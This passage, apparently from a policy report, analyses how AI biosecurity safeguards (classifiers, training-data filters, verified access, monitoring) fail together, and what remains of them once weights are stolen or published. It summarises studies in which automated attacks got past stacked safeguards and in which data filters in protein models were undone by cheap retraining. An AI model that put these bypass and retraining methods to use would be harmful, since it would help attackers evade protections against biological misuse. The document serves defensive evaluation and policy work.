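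Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and that using several versions could still be worthwhile. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that two replications with AI coding agents also found substantial joint failure. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated the experiment, found that running several versions still improved reliability on average.

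### Why separate barriers miss the same requests

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained such results mathematically at about the same time. Some inputs are harder than others for every program, so failures cluster on the hard ones even if the programs have nothing else in common. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the idea to defences against deliberate attack. They showed that the rate at which two defences both miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the attacks that are hard for one defence tend to be hard for the other.

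In the invented example below, barrier A misses 5% of harmful requests overall and barrier B misses 10%. Their misses are independent within each kind of request.

| Harmful requests | Share of total | A misses | B misses, if it is weak where A is weak | B misses, if it is strong where A is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 80% | 1% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Disguised | 20% | 21% | 40% | 2% |
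| All | 100% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Missed by both A and B | | | 1.7% | 0.2% |

If disguise defeats both barriers, together they miss more than three times the 0.5% you would get by multiplying their miss rates. That is still a third of what A misses alone, so correlated barriers can be worth having. If B is instead good at recognising disguise, the two together miss less than independent barriers would, even though B's overall miss rate is the same.

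Littlewood and Strigini call this second approach tailored diversity, meaning that each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. It takes more than hiring separate teams or buying from different suppliers, which can realistically make failures independent at best. Developers also need to measure how often each barrier misses each type of attack, because an average over all attacks hides where each barrier is weak.

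This matters more because attackers choose the mix of requests. If all attackers learned to disguise their requests, 8.4% would get past both barriers in the unfavourable case and 0.4% in the favourable one. The older theory assumed that inputs arrive in some fixed proportion, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that an attacker can look for whatever the defences have in common.

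### Seven safeguards around a small model

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured how strongly the failures of any two language-model safeguards are correlated. They applied seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. One was a guard model, a classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks both requests and answers. The others were two probes, two filters for unusual text, an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a method that takes a majority vote over several altered copies of each request.

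The researchers ran automated attacks against each safeguard separately, trying to get harmful answers to 100 questions. They ran every attack three times and recorded which questions it succeeded on. They then calculated the correlation between these records for all 21 pairs of safeguards.

They also attacked the model three times with no safeguards. Any two of those runs tended to succeed on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62. Safeguards can't have caused this overlap, so a pair of safeguards has to correlate clearly above 0.62 before the correlation is evidence of a shared weakness. No pair did. The 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, and any excess over 0.62 was well within the measurement error.

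Much of the correlation arose because the model gave harmful answers to some questions readily and to others rarely, whichever safeguard was in place. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation among those 15 pairs. On Llama 2, a second model that refuses more readily, it removed 34%. The safeguards did fail together, but largely for the reason Eckhardt and Lee had proposed, and the study could not show that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond these differences between questions.

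The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. This is weak evidence that the barriers fail independently, because the guard model let through only 3% of the attacks (against 74% with no safeguard), leaving very few misses to compare. Correlation is hardest to measure for the strongest barriers, which developers rely on most.

How well the guard model worked also depended on the kind of attack. It let through 19% under a second kind of automated attack, even though that attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. A miss rate or correlation measured against one kind of attack may not hold for another.

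Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards in combination. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57% of attacks, only 8 percentage points fewer than the best of them alone. Based on the separate tests, the expected figure was 47%, the share of questions on which the attack had beaten all six safeguards individually. They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Chance may also explain part of it, because a question counted towards the 47% only if six separate attacks all succeeded, while a single success was enough against the combined system.

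The seven safeguards together refused 83% of one set of harmless requests and 398 of the 400 in another. When the safeguards were tested separately on the first set, the most restrictive refused 39%, and 60% of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard. Testing each safeguard alone therefore made the combination look safer and less burdensome to legitimate users than it was.

These models are small and old, and each attack used a single message. Current safeguards may complement each other better, as the probe and the classifier did in Cunningham and colleagues' newer system. But buying a second classifier from another company does not guarantee this. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that models from different providers also make correlated errors. All seven tested safeguards act while the model runs, so the study does not directly apply to training filters or verified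 access.

### A blind spot across 52 models

The BioTIER results suggest that different developers' safeguards have gaps in the same places. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models blocked none of the questions in one theme of the Catastrophe Avoidance set. The researchers keep that theme's subject secret for safety. Even the four strictest models, all Claude models, often answered its questions, which accounted for 42–45% of the restricted questions they answered.

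The developers may have started from similar lists of dangerous subjects, or the questions may look harmless to any system. The developers may also have considered the theme and judged it less dangerous than Marshall and colleagues do. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the theme.

A stricter model tended to refuse nearly everything that a laxer one refused, and more. Adding the laxer model as an extra check therefore achieves almost nothing, because the joint miss rate is that of the stricter model. The last row of the first table shows this case, where the correlation is as high as it can be.

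Two Grok models were exceptions and refused a noticeably different set of questions from other models of similar strictness. A model like these might give a developer a more useful second opinion on biology requests than another typical model would, even if it refused fewer requests overall.

Overlap also limits what an attacker can gain by asking several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 95.2% of the restricted questions, and a group of six models answered 97.5%. In July, four leading hosted models together answered about 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to the total. An attacker mainly needs to find the most permissive model that is capable enough to help, rather than combine answers from many.

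BioTIER tests each model together with its developer's safeguards, so it can't show which barrier failed. Determining that requires considering the barriers in pairs.

### Training filters and classifiers

A training filter and a classifier both depend on someone's definition of hazardous knowledge. Using one list for both, as Marshall and colleagues propose, is convenient, but if the list omits a hazard, the model will train on documents about it and the classifier won't block the model's answers. A developer that had not thought of the secret theme would have left it off the list.

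The two barriers can also be technically similar, since a training filter like Chen and colleagues' is a classifier. Even if a developer wrote separate rules for each barrier, the same experts would probably advise on both.

Most other misses should affect only one of the two barriers. Disguised wording can get past a classifier, but it can't extract knowledge that the weights don't contain. If a filter misses a hazardous document because of its unusual format, a classifier may still recognise the answer when somebody asks about it. If a user supplies a document that the filter removed, the classifier can still check what the model does with it. The overlap in failures therefore depends on how many dangerous requests concern hazards that nobody listed, and how many concern known hazards in disguised wording.

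A developer could have separate teams define the hazards for each barrier. This would probably reduce the number of hazards that both barriers miss, but not to zero, since programmers at two universities made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment. It would also tend to block more of the answers that legitimate researchers need. If each barrier blocks 2% of those answers, the two together block 2% if they block the same ones and 4% if there is no overlap.

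### Classifiers and verified access

An attacker who writes convincingly about vaccine research can deceive both a classifier and the person who reviews an application, because both receive the same misleading evidence. Real expertise, like that of the scientists in Anthropic's September threat report, makes both the technical text and the paperwork look legitimate. Vetting adds the most protection when it uses evidence from outside the request, such as a visit to the laboratory or a call to a biosafety officer.

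Treating verified access and the classifier as layers has a more basic problem. The formula for joint misses assumes that both barriers judge the same request and that either one can stop it. But approval relaxes the classifier, so reviewers who mistakenly approve an attacker also make the classifier more likely to miss that attacker's hazardous requests.

Suppose a public classifier misses 5% of an attacker's requests and the relaxed one for approved users misses 60%. Vetting approves 10% of malicious applicants, and the rest go back to the public model. The overall miss rate is then 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 5%, or 10.5%. That is about twice the rate if everyone used the public classifier. It is also far above the 0.5% obtained by multiplying vetting's 10% error rate by the public classifier's 5% miss rate.

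Verified access can still be worthwhile, because without it a developer that wanted to serve virologists might have to relax the public classifier, and the attacker's requests would then succeed 60% of the time. It is better understood as an exemption that lets the developer keep the public classifier strict than as another barrier behind it.

Verified access and classifiers still act as layers for anything that remains blocked after approval, such as questions about the most strictly regulated pathogens under Marshall and colleagues' scheme. An impostor would have to both deceive the reviewers and get past a classifier. Monitoring helps in a similar way, provided that approved users are still monitored.

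### Training filters and verified access

Data filtering and user vetting have the least in common of the barriers. Filtering removes documents before the model is trained, while vetting screens people and institutions long afterwards. A forged letter of support can't restore a finding that was filtered out of the training data, and a paper that the filter misses doesn't help an impostor get approved. Even if reviewers approved an insider with genuine credentials, the model would still not have learned the filtered material.

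The two barriers are independent only for material that the developer removes from every version of the model. If approval gives a user an unfiltered copy or switches on a removable module, one vetting mistake defeats both barriers, as it does when approval relaxes a classifier. They are therefore most independent for the narrow Catastrophe Avoidance material, and that independence largely disappears for dual-use research, which approved scientists are meant to receive.

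A state programme can also defeat both barriers, but it must defeat each separately, using real credentials to pass the vetting and its own data to fill the gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Stolen weights

Stolen weights run without classifiers, account checks or monitoring, so theft is a common cause in Eslamimehr's sense. Suppose a state attacker has a 10% chance of stealing the weights and, if the theft fails, the hosted barriers together miss 0.5% of its requests. Its overall chance of getting a given answer is about 10.5%. Perfect classifiers and perfect vetting would lower that only to 10%, so most of the remaining improvement has to come from securing the weights. Against a novice with almost no chance of stealing them, the same effort would help more if applied to classifiers.

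The 10% figure is invented, but Anthropic has acknowledged that the risk from a determined state attacker could be significant. Eslamimehr excludes theft of the weights from SAGE's formal guarantees, so a developer relying on them would still need to estimate this risk separately.

If someone steals a model, they can run it without the classifiers or access checks, so only a barrier in the weights remains. The groups most capable of stealing a model are also likely to be good at retraining it to remove that barrier. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data would therefore add more protection against a criminal gang that bought a stolen copy than against the state that stole it.

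### Which attackers get past everything

Some attackers are harder to stop than others, just as some requests are, so barriers' failures can be correlated even when the barriers work in unrelated ways. Suppose three barriers face a group of attackers, of whom 90% are novices and 10% work for states. Each barrier misses 2% of the novices and 60% of the state attackers, and within each group the barriers' misses are independent.

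Each barrier then misses 7.8% of all attackers. About 2.2% get past all three, which is 45 times the roughly 0.05% that multiplying the three rates would suggest. Nearly all of them work for states. A single average would make the system look far safer against states than it is, and somewhat less safe against novices.

The table gives a judgement about each pair, based on the reasoning above.

| Pair | What could defeat both | What would usually defeat only one | Likely overlap |
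|---|---|---|---|
| Training filter and classifier | A hazard missing from a shared definition | Disguised wording, or a document that the user supplies | Moderate |
| Classifier and verified access | A convincing false purpose, an approval that relaxes the classifier, or stolen weights | An obviously dangerous request from an impostor, if the classifier still blocks the subject | High |
| Training filter and verified access | A state programme with credentials and its own data, or an approval that unlocks the unfiltered version | A forged application, or a hazardous paper that the filter overlooked | Low, if the filter applies to every version |

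No study has measured how correlated failures are across all three barriers. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* raises a similar question about AI agents, and describes whether their layers of protection fail independently enough as a key unanswered question. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which examines fixed rules and language-model judges that approve agents' actions, describes the experiment with seven safeguards as the closest earlier measurement.

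Measuring all three would be difficult even for a developer with full access to its own systems. If two barriers jointly miss 0.5% of attacks, researchers would need about 2,000 attempts to observe ten joint misses. A script can send a classifier that many requests in an afternoon, but nobody can put 2,000 fictitious institutes through vetting. Vetting also happens once per applicant, whereas a classifier checks every request, so researchers would first have to decide what counts as the same case for both.

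## What remains when the weights are public

When someone steals a model's weights, the classifiers and access checks stay on the developer's computers. Publishing the weights has the same effect, except that anyone can get a copy. Some developers publish anyway because open weights have advantages for science and security. The only safeguards that remain in downloaded copies are those built into the weights.

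### What a download leaves behind

Monitoring, classifiers and user bans work only while the developer controls access to the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026). Weaknesses also become harder to fix. A company that hosts its model can correct one for every user at once, but people who run their own copies get the correction only if they install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

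A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but anyone can switch it off. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing one because it prevents some accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated attackers and gives companies that build on the model a starting point. These benefits depend on a better classifier than the ready-made ones LatchBio tested.

Refusal training remains in published weights, but it is fragile. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks in AISI's cyber tests, but too inconsistently to get in the way. A company that trains a downloaded model further on harmless data can also weaken its refusals by accident. Many attackers would not need to remove refusals themselves, because others have already published versions that don't refuse, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* points out.

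Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into four groups, from ordinary users who never alter the weights to organisations with resources like a developer's. A skilled team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. Safeguards in open weights may therefore stop a novice only if they also stop the most capable person willing to share an altered copy.

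Gaps in what the model knows are harder to remove, because somebody has to fill them.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein models are well suited to measuring how long such gaps last, because developers usually publish their weights and most of the relevant data is public. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of models trained to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences.

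The team compared unfiltered models with models trained on filtered data. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any closely related proteins from other organisms, about 4.8%.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. The team also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. Filtering clearly worsened the rankings only in the two largest models. The third test was to predict which parts of a folded protein touch, and filtering made models with 150 million parameters or more worse at this for viral proteins.

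The effects grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at ranking viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. Rathi and Radford had seen a similar trend in language models, so there is some evidence that filtering stays effective as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters.

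The averages hide large differences between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the decline in the ability to predict viral sequences. The unfiltered model had been best at this family, so its performance there had the most room to fall. Filtering barely changed the ranking of mutations for the influenza family. A developer that checked only the average could easily conclude, wrongly, that its filter had removed knowledge of a dangerous virus.

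Filtering out some viral families had little effect on predictions about the others. Maiwald and colleagues consider this encouraging for controls on new data, such as the tiers Bloomfield and colleagues propose, because a model apparently can't learn much about one family from the rest.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

The team then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins missing from their original training data. This restored nearly all of the lost performance at very little cost. The table shows the computing cost of undoing the broadest filter, at the paper's rate of $4 an hour for one high-end chip.

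| Parameters | Loss in ranking viral mutations (correlation, where 1 is perfect) | Cost of restoring predictions of viral sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Not significant | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | Not significant | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | $47–79 |

Larger models needed more data to recover, contrary to what Maiwald and colleagues had expected. The larger models learned faster but had more to regain. The team suggests that the amount of data needed could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but the figures are a weak basis for extrapolation. The amount rose 9- to 16-fold between 150 million and 650 million parameters, then only 3- to 6-fold over a similar increase in size. The team also trained just one model of each kind.

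Retraining made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two high-end chips for four retraining runs, so one full run would take close to ten chip-hours and cost about $50.

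That estimate assumes the attacker has a suitable set of documents and the skill to train a language model. It may also be too low, because it covers the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and The Counterfactual notes that the filtered models were still well below the unfiltered one afterwards. But even a computing bill ten times as high would not stop a serious attacker.

The protection therefore depends mainly on the documents and skill that retraining requires. A person who can find and recognise the right papers may have less need for a model to explain them. Both are hard for a novice to obtain, but they are no longer needed once somebody else publishes the retrained weights. A filter in an open model thus delays misuse for a period nobody can predict.

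### Evo 2 and ESM3

Evo 2 and ESM3, the two models that Bloomfield and colleagues cite, are examples of filtering before release. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The open version of ESM3 lost little of its ability to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins.

Boyi Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe an attempt to undo Evo 2's filter in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the model on viruses related to the type they were testing, which was missing from its original training data. After less than an hour of training on one chip, the model could predict sequences of the missing type about as well as harmless sequences from the original data.

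They also found that signals inside the unaltered model could predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as an ESM-2 model trained on viruses. A filter can apparently stop a model from expressing an ability while leaving much of the basis for it in the weights, perhaps because viral proteins follow some of the same rules as other proteins.

These results are less alarming than they sound. Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects scored only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect, which Boyi Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. Their data on the severity of viral disease covered only influenza A. Maiwald and colleagues add that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lost performance retraining recovers.

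Evo 2 learned about a virus missing from its training data from that virus's relatives, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found little transfer from one viral family to another. Both findings make sense if models can learn about a virus from its close relatives but not from distant ones. A developer would then have to remove a dangerous virus's whole family from the training data, which would hinder legitimate virologists more, or accept that an attacker could retrain the model on milder relatives.

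### Deciding before release

If most barriers disappear on release, the developer has to make its main safety decision beforehand. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. The assessment should cover both the model itself and altered versions that other people might produce.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and channels for reporting problems |
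| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted researchers or approved users, or hosts the model while it considers publishing the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should leave the green zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. They also want developers to test the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make by retraining the model. They weigh this danger against how well society can absorb the harm, for example whether companies that sell DNA screen their orders. The framework relies on overall judgement instead of fixed scores, so two developers could place the same model in different zones.

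Most of the recommended protection comes before release, starting with filtering the training data. As Tse and colleagues write, a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user", but the protein experiments show that a user may be able to teach it to the model for less than $80. The framework also recommends other defences alongside filtering. It mentions removable modules, but notes that researchers have demonstrated them only at small scale.

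Identity checks fall to the platforms that distribute the weights and the companies that run the model for others. A platform could ask the virologist's institute for credentials before letting it download a model. After that, nothing technical prevents someone at the institute from passing on a copy, and altered versions that users upload often lose the original restrictions on use. A company that hosts the model has more control because it can still apply classifiers and monitor its customers. Neither check works if the same weights are freely available elsewhere.

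The framework's example of a staged approach is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. The company cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model as a hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. The early stages gave defenders a head start and would have let Z.AI stop the release if the partners had found something serious, but none of the earlier controls applied to the weights once they were public.

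The framework is voluntary, and one of its two authors is a company it would govern. Governments have not filled the gap. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What Beam's developers filtered

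Tse and colleagues treat the removal of hazardous content as the leading defence for an open model. Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection, falls well short of this advice. It has 501 billion parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists data filtering among the model's safety measures, but Reflection has yet to add filters for individual harms such as weapons.

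The missing filter seems to matter. Beam scored 61% on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models. A score of 31% would beat the median expert. Beam's main protection is therefore its training to refuse, which a downloader can remove more easily than any other protection. That training is stronger than most open models', and Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's restricted questions.

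A narrow filter might not have changed much. OpenAI had filtered some weapons-related text out of the training data for gpt-oss-120b, one of the other 12 models, but all 13 scored at least 48%. The questions cover practical skills and troubleshooting, and a filter aimed at weapons would probably not remove text about those. But without an unfiltered version of the model to compare, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what its filter achieved.

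Reflection justifies the release in terms of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. To help measure it, the company gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Half used a pre-launch version of Beam and half used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

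Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial had too few participants to rule out occasional help, and the one high score is a reason to run a larger trial. It also doesn't show how much the models help people with some training in biology, who may gain more.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. But when every developer applies the test in turn, each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, so the tolerated risk gradually rises without anyone deciding that the total is acceptable. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and recommend that developers periodically review the overall trend.

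### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. On 3 December, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights in November. On its own index, the research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

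The gap is wider in cybersecurity. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, it performed like closed models released four months earlier. On one network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it did not tune its methods for them.

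The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Yet by Raschka's measure, its general ability was only about three months behind.

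The latest cyber estimate comes from another Epoch AI analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised it in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. By then GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

| Subject | Open-weight model | Lag | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability | Best available at each time | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, since January 2026 |
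| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
| Biology | – | No comparable estimate | – |

Barry's figure predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the cyber gap may have changed. All these measures also start from the public release of closed models. Developers may have had equally strong models in private before then, so the true gap is probably longer.

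There seems to be no published lag of this kind for biology. SecureBio mentions about four months in its discussion of biosecurity safeguards, but the figure appears to describe models in general. The Beam report compares biology scores only among open models. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% on text-only questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while human experts averaged 21.1%. Open models are well ahead of experts on written tests, but these results don't show how many months they are behind closed models. The example of cybersecurity is a reason not to assume that the general figure applies to biology.

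### Whether barriers on closed models still matter

SecureBio argues that even the most robust safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. An attacker whom Claude refuses can ask another model, as the microbiologists did with their question about saponin.

The argument is quite strong for help with known biological hazards. By Raschka's measure of general ability, Amazon's open model Ergo now matches Claude Fable 5, the June 2026 model on which Anthropic blocked almost all biology. General ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, but the virology and pathogen scores support the same conclusion. A novice who wants coaching through standard laboratory work can probably already get much of it from an open model.

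Barriers still protect whatever the newest closed models can do and open ones cannot. Each ability stays protected only until open models catch up, but there will be something to protect as long as closed models stay ahead. Barriers are most valuable for abilities close to the developers' upper thresholds, such as designing a new threat, where even experts and states might gain from the best available model.

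The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. AISI describes the cyber lag as a window in which people with access to the strongest closed models can prepare. Six months is long enough to find and fix many software flaws, but not for every hospital to install the fixes. Developing a vaccine or making DNA screening compulsory can take years, so a six-month delay would probably add less safety in biology.

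The argument from open models also becomes circular if everyone adopts it. A closed developer could drop its barriers because open models already answer hazardous questions, while an open developer publishes because its model adds little to what is already available. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but together they leave no barriers. If open developers filtered out the most dangerous material, the barriers on closed models would regain some of their value.

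Attackers have little financial reason to stay with closed models. AISI estimates that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models. The expensive hardware and technical skill needed to run the largest models privately are still an obstacle for a lone novice. A novice could instead rent access from a hosting company, but the company could then notice misuse.

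### What open weights offer

The virologist with the inconsistent measurements has good reasons to want an open model. It can run on the institute's own computers, so unpublished data stays there. It will behave the same way next year, and no developer can retire it, tighten its classifier mid-project or withdraw it under a government order. A laboratory with little money, or one in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, may have no other way to use a strong model.

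Researchers can also adapt open models to neglected languages and specialised tasks, and outsiders can check a developer's claims about them. Some safety research is possible only with the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for this reason. Much of what researchers know about how filters fail comes from experiments on models that people could download and retrain. Open weights also spread control over AI beyond a few companies and countries, and Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of releasing them.

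Defenders also benefit from public weights. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls that overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

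Both points are fair for cybersecurity, where the same ability to find flaws serves attack and defence. The case for openness is weaker for the narrowest biological hazards. A model that can explain how to evade the screening of DNA orders does not make a hospital safer, and few scientists would miss that knowledge. Leaving it out of an open model would keep almost all of the benefits of openness, even if someone eventually puts it back.

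## Choosing a combination and testing it

A developer can choose its barriers in seven steps. The order matters because the early answers rule out some of the later options.

1. Fix the adversary and the knowledge. Nobody can test a goal such as "prevent biological misuse", but a developer can test whether a novice with an ordinary account gets useful help with evading DNA screening. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning broad policies into requirements of this kind, and naming the attackers and any assumptions.
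2. Ask who will hold the weights. If the weights will be public, the developer needs a barrier inside them or a reason to believe that the model is safe without one.
3. Choose the main barrier, the one that hinders this adversary most at a cost legitimate users can bear.
4. Add a barrier that fails for different reasons. The developer should ask what would defeat the main barrier and whether the same thing would defeat the new one.
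5. Price the over-refusal. The developer should count blocked sessions separately for professionals, because an average over all traffic hides them.
6. Test the assembled system by attacking it.
7. Test again after each change. Tse and colleagues would repeat the affected tests whenever a developer changes the training data, the post-training, the model's design, its tools or the way it is released. For a hosted model, the list should also include changes to classifiers and approval rules, since these can alter refusal rates within a week.

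Testing the parts separately is still useful. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, separate tests find weak components earlier, while combined tests can reveal problems in how components interact, even when each works correctly alone.

Testing a safeguard on a fixed set of prompts is a poor substitute for attacking it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a probe given one harmful and one harmless prompt scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the prompts from their automated attack, which had pushed its scores into the range for harmless text. They also set several safeguards to block 1% of one collection of harmless requests, but the safeguards blocked different percentages of other collections. A developer should therefore measure over-refusal on requests like those its own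 users send.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a hosted assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 900,000 are ordinary, 99,900 are professional dual-use work like the virologist's, and 100 are malicious. A classifier stops 95% of the malicious sessions, 90% of the professional ones and 0.5% of the ordinary ones. All figures in this example are invented.

The developer then verifies the users behind 60% of the professional sessions and turns off the classifier for them. It also mistakenly approves the people behind 2% of the malicious sessions, so they bypass the classifier too. Finally, the developer filters the public model's training data, which makes half of the classifier's misses useless to the attacker.

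| Arrangement | Malicious sessions that succeed | Professional sessions blocked | Ordinary sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 5 | 89,910 | 4,500 |
| Classifier, lifted for approved users | 6.9 | 35,964 | 4,500 |
| The same, with a filtered public model | About 4.5 | 35,964 | 4,500 |
| The same, if attackers supply the missing documents | 6.9 | 35,964 | 4,500 |

In the second row, mistaken approvals let two malicious sessions succeed, and the classifier misses 5% of the other 98, or 4.9. Verification therefore unblocks 53,946 professional sessions but lets 1.9 more malicious ones succeed, a ratio of about 28,000 to one.

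The filter halves the 4.9 misses but does not stop the two approved attackers, who have the full version. Its benefit disappears if the attackers supply their own documents. The real result would probably fall between the last two rows, because a novice may not know which documents to look for.

With the filter in place and no documents supplied, the combination is safer than the classifier alone only if vetting approves fewer than about 2.6% of malicious users. At 3%, about 5.4 malicious sessions succeed. A developer would struggle to distinguish 2.6% from 3% in testing, because it can stage only a limited number of false applications.

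The table also leaves out sessions in which professionals get a vague or wrong answer because of the filter. The classifier lets through 3,996 sessions from professionals without approval. If the filter spoils half of those answers too, about 2,000 sessions a month are affected.

### A hosted general assistant

A general assistant such as Fable mainly has to stop novices and unapproved experts, and its developer keeps the weights private. A classifier is the natural main barrier because the developer can update it and it also covers documents that users supply.

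Monitoring complements the classifier well against novices, because their failed attempts trigger alarms. A training filter limited to the Catastrophe Avoidance material adds some protection against the classifier's misses and against theft, and few researchers would notice it. Verified access then spares the professionals who would otherwise face most of the blocking.

The developer has to test every form in which it sells the model, because an attacker can choose the weakest. Fable's fallback and data storage, for example, depend on how a customer accesses the model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends that developers report separately on each major configuration of a model. Testers should also attack the fallback model, since its answer may be enough for an attacker.

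### A hosted research model for vetted laboratories

Laboratories apply for a research model because they need answers that a public classifier would block, so vetting has to be the main barrier. The remaining adversaries are impostors, insiders, people with stolen credentials and scientists working for a state programme. A second barrier helps against them only if it stays on for approved users.

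Close monitoring meets that condition, and a small user base keeps the review workload manageable. In the worked example, approved professionals account for 59,940 sessions a month. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have about 600 sessions to read, compared with about 10,000 if it covered all users. GovAI likewise recommends adding oversight to compensate wherever a trusted-access programme relaxes the model's restrictions. By that standard, a developer should not offer its least restricted model without monitoring, even to customers it knows well.

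In case someone is approved by mistake, it would also help to leave the Catastrophe Avoidance material out of the research model and to keep blocking questions about the most strictly regulated pathogens.

One drawback of vetting is that some scientists never get access. A developer that counts only refused requests will miss them, so it should also record rejected and abandoned applications and ask why people gave up.

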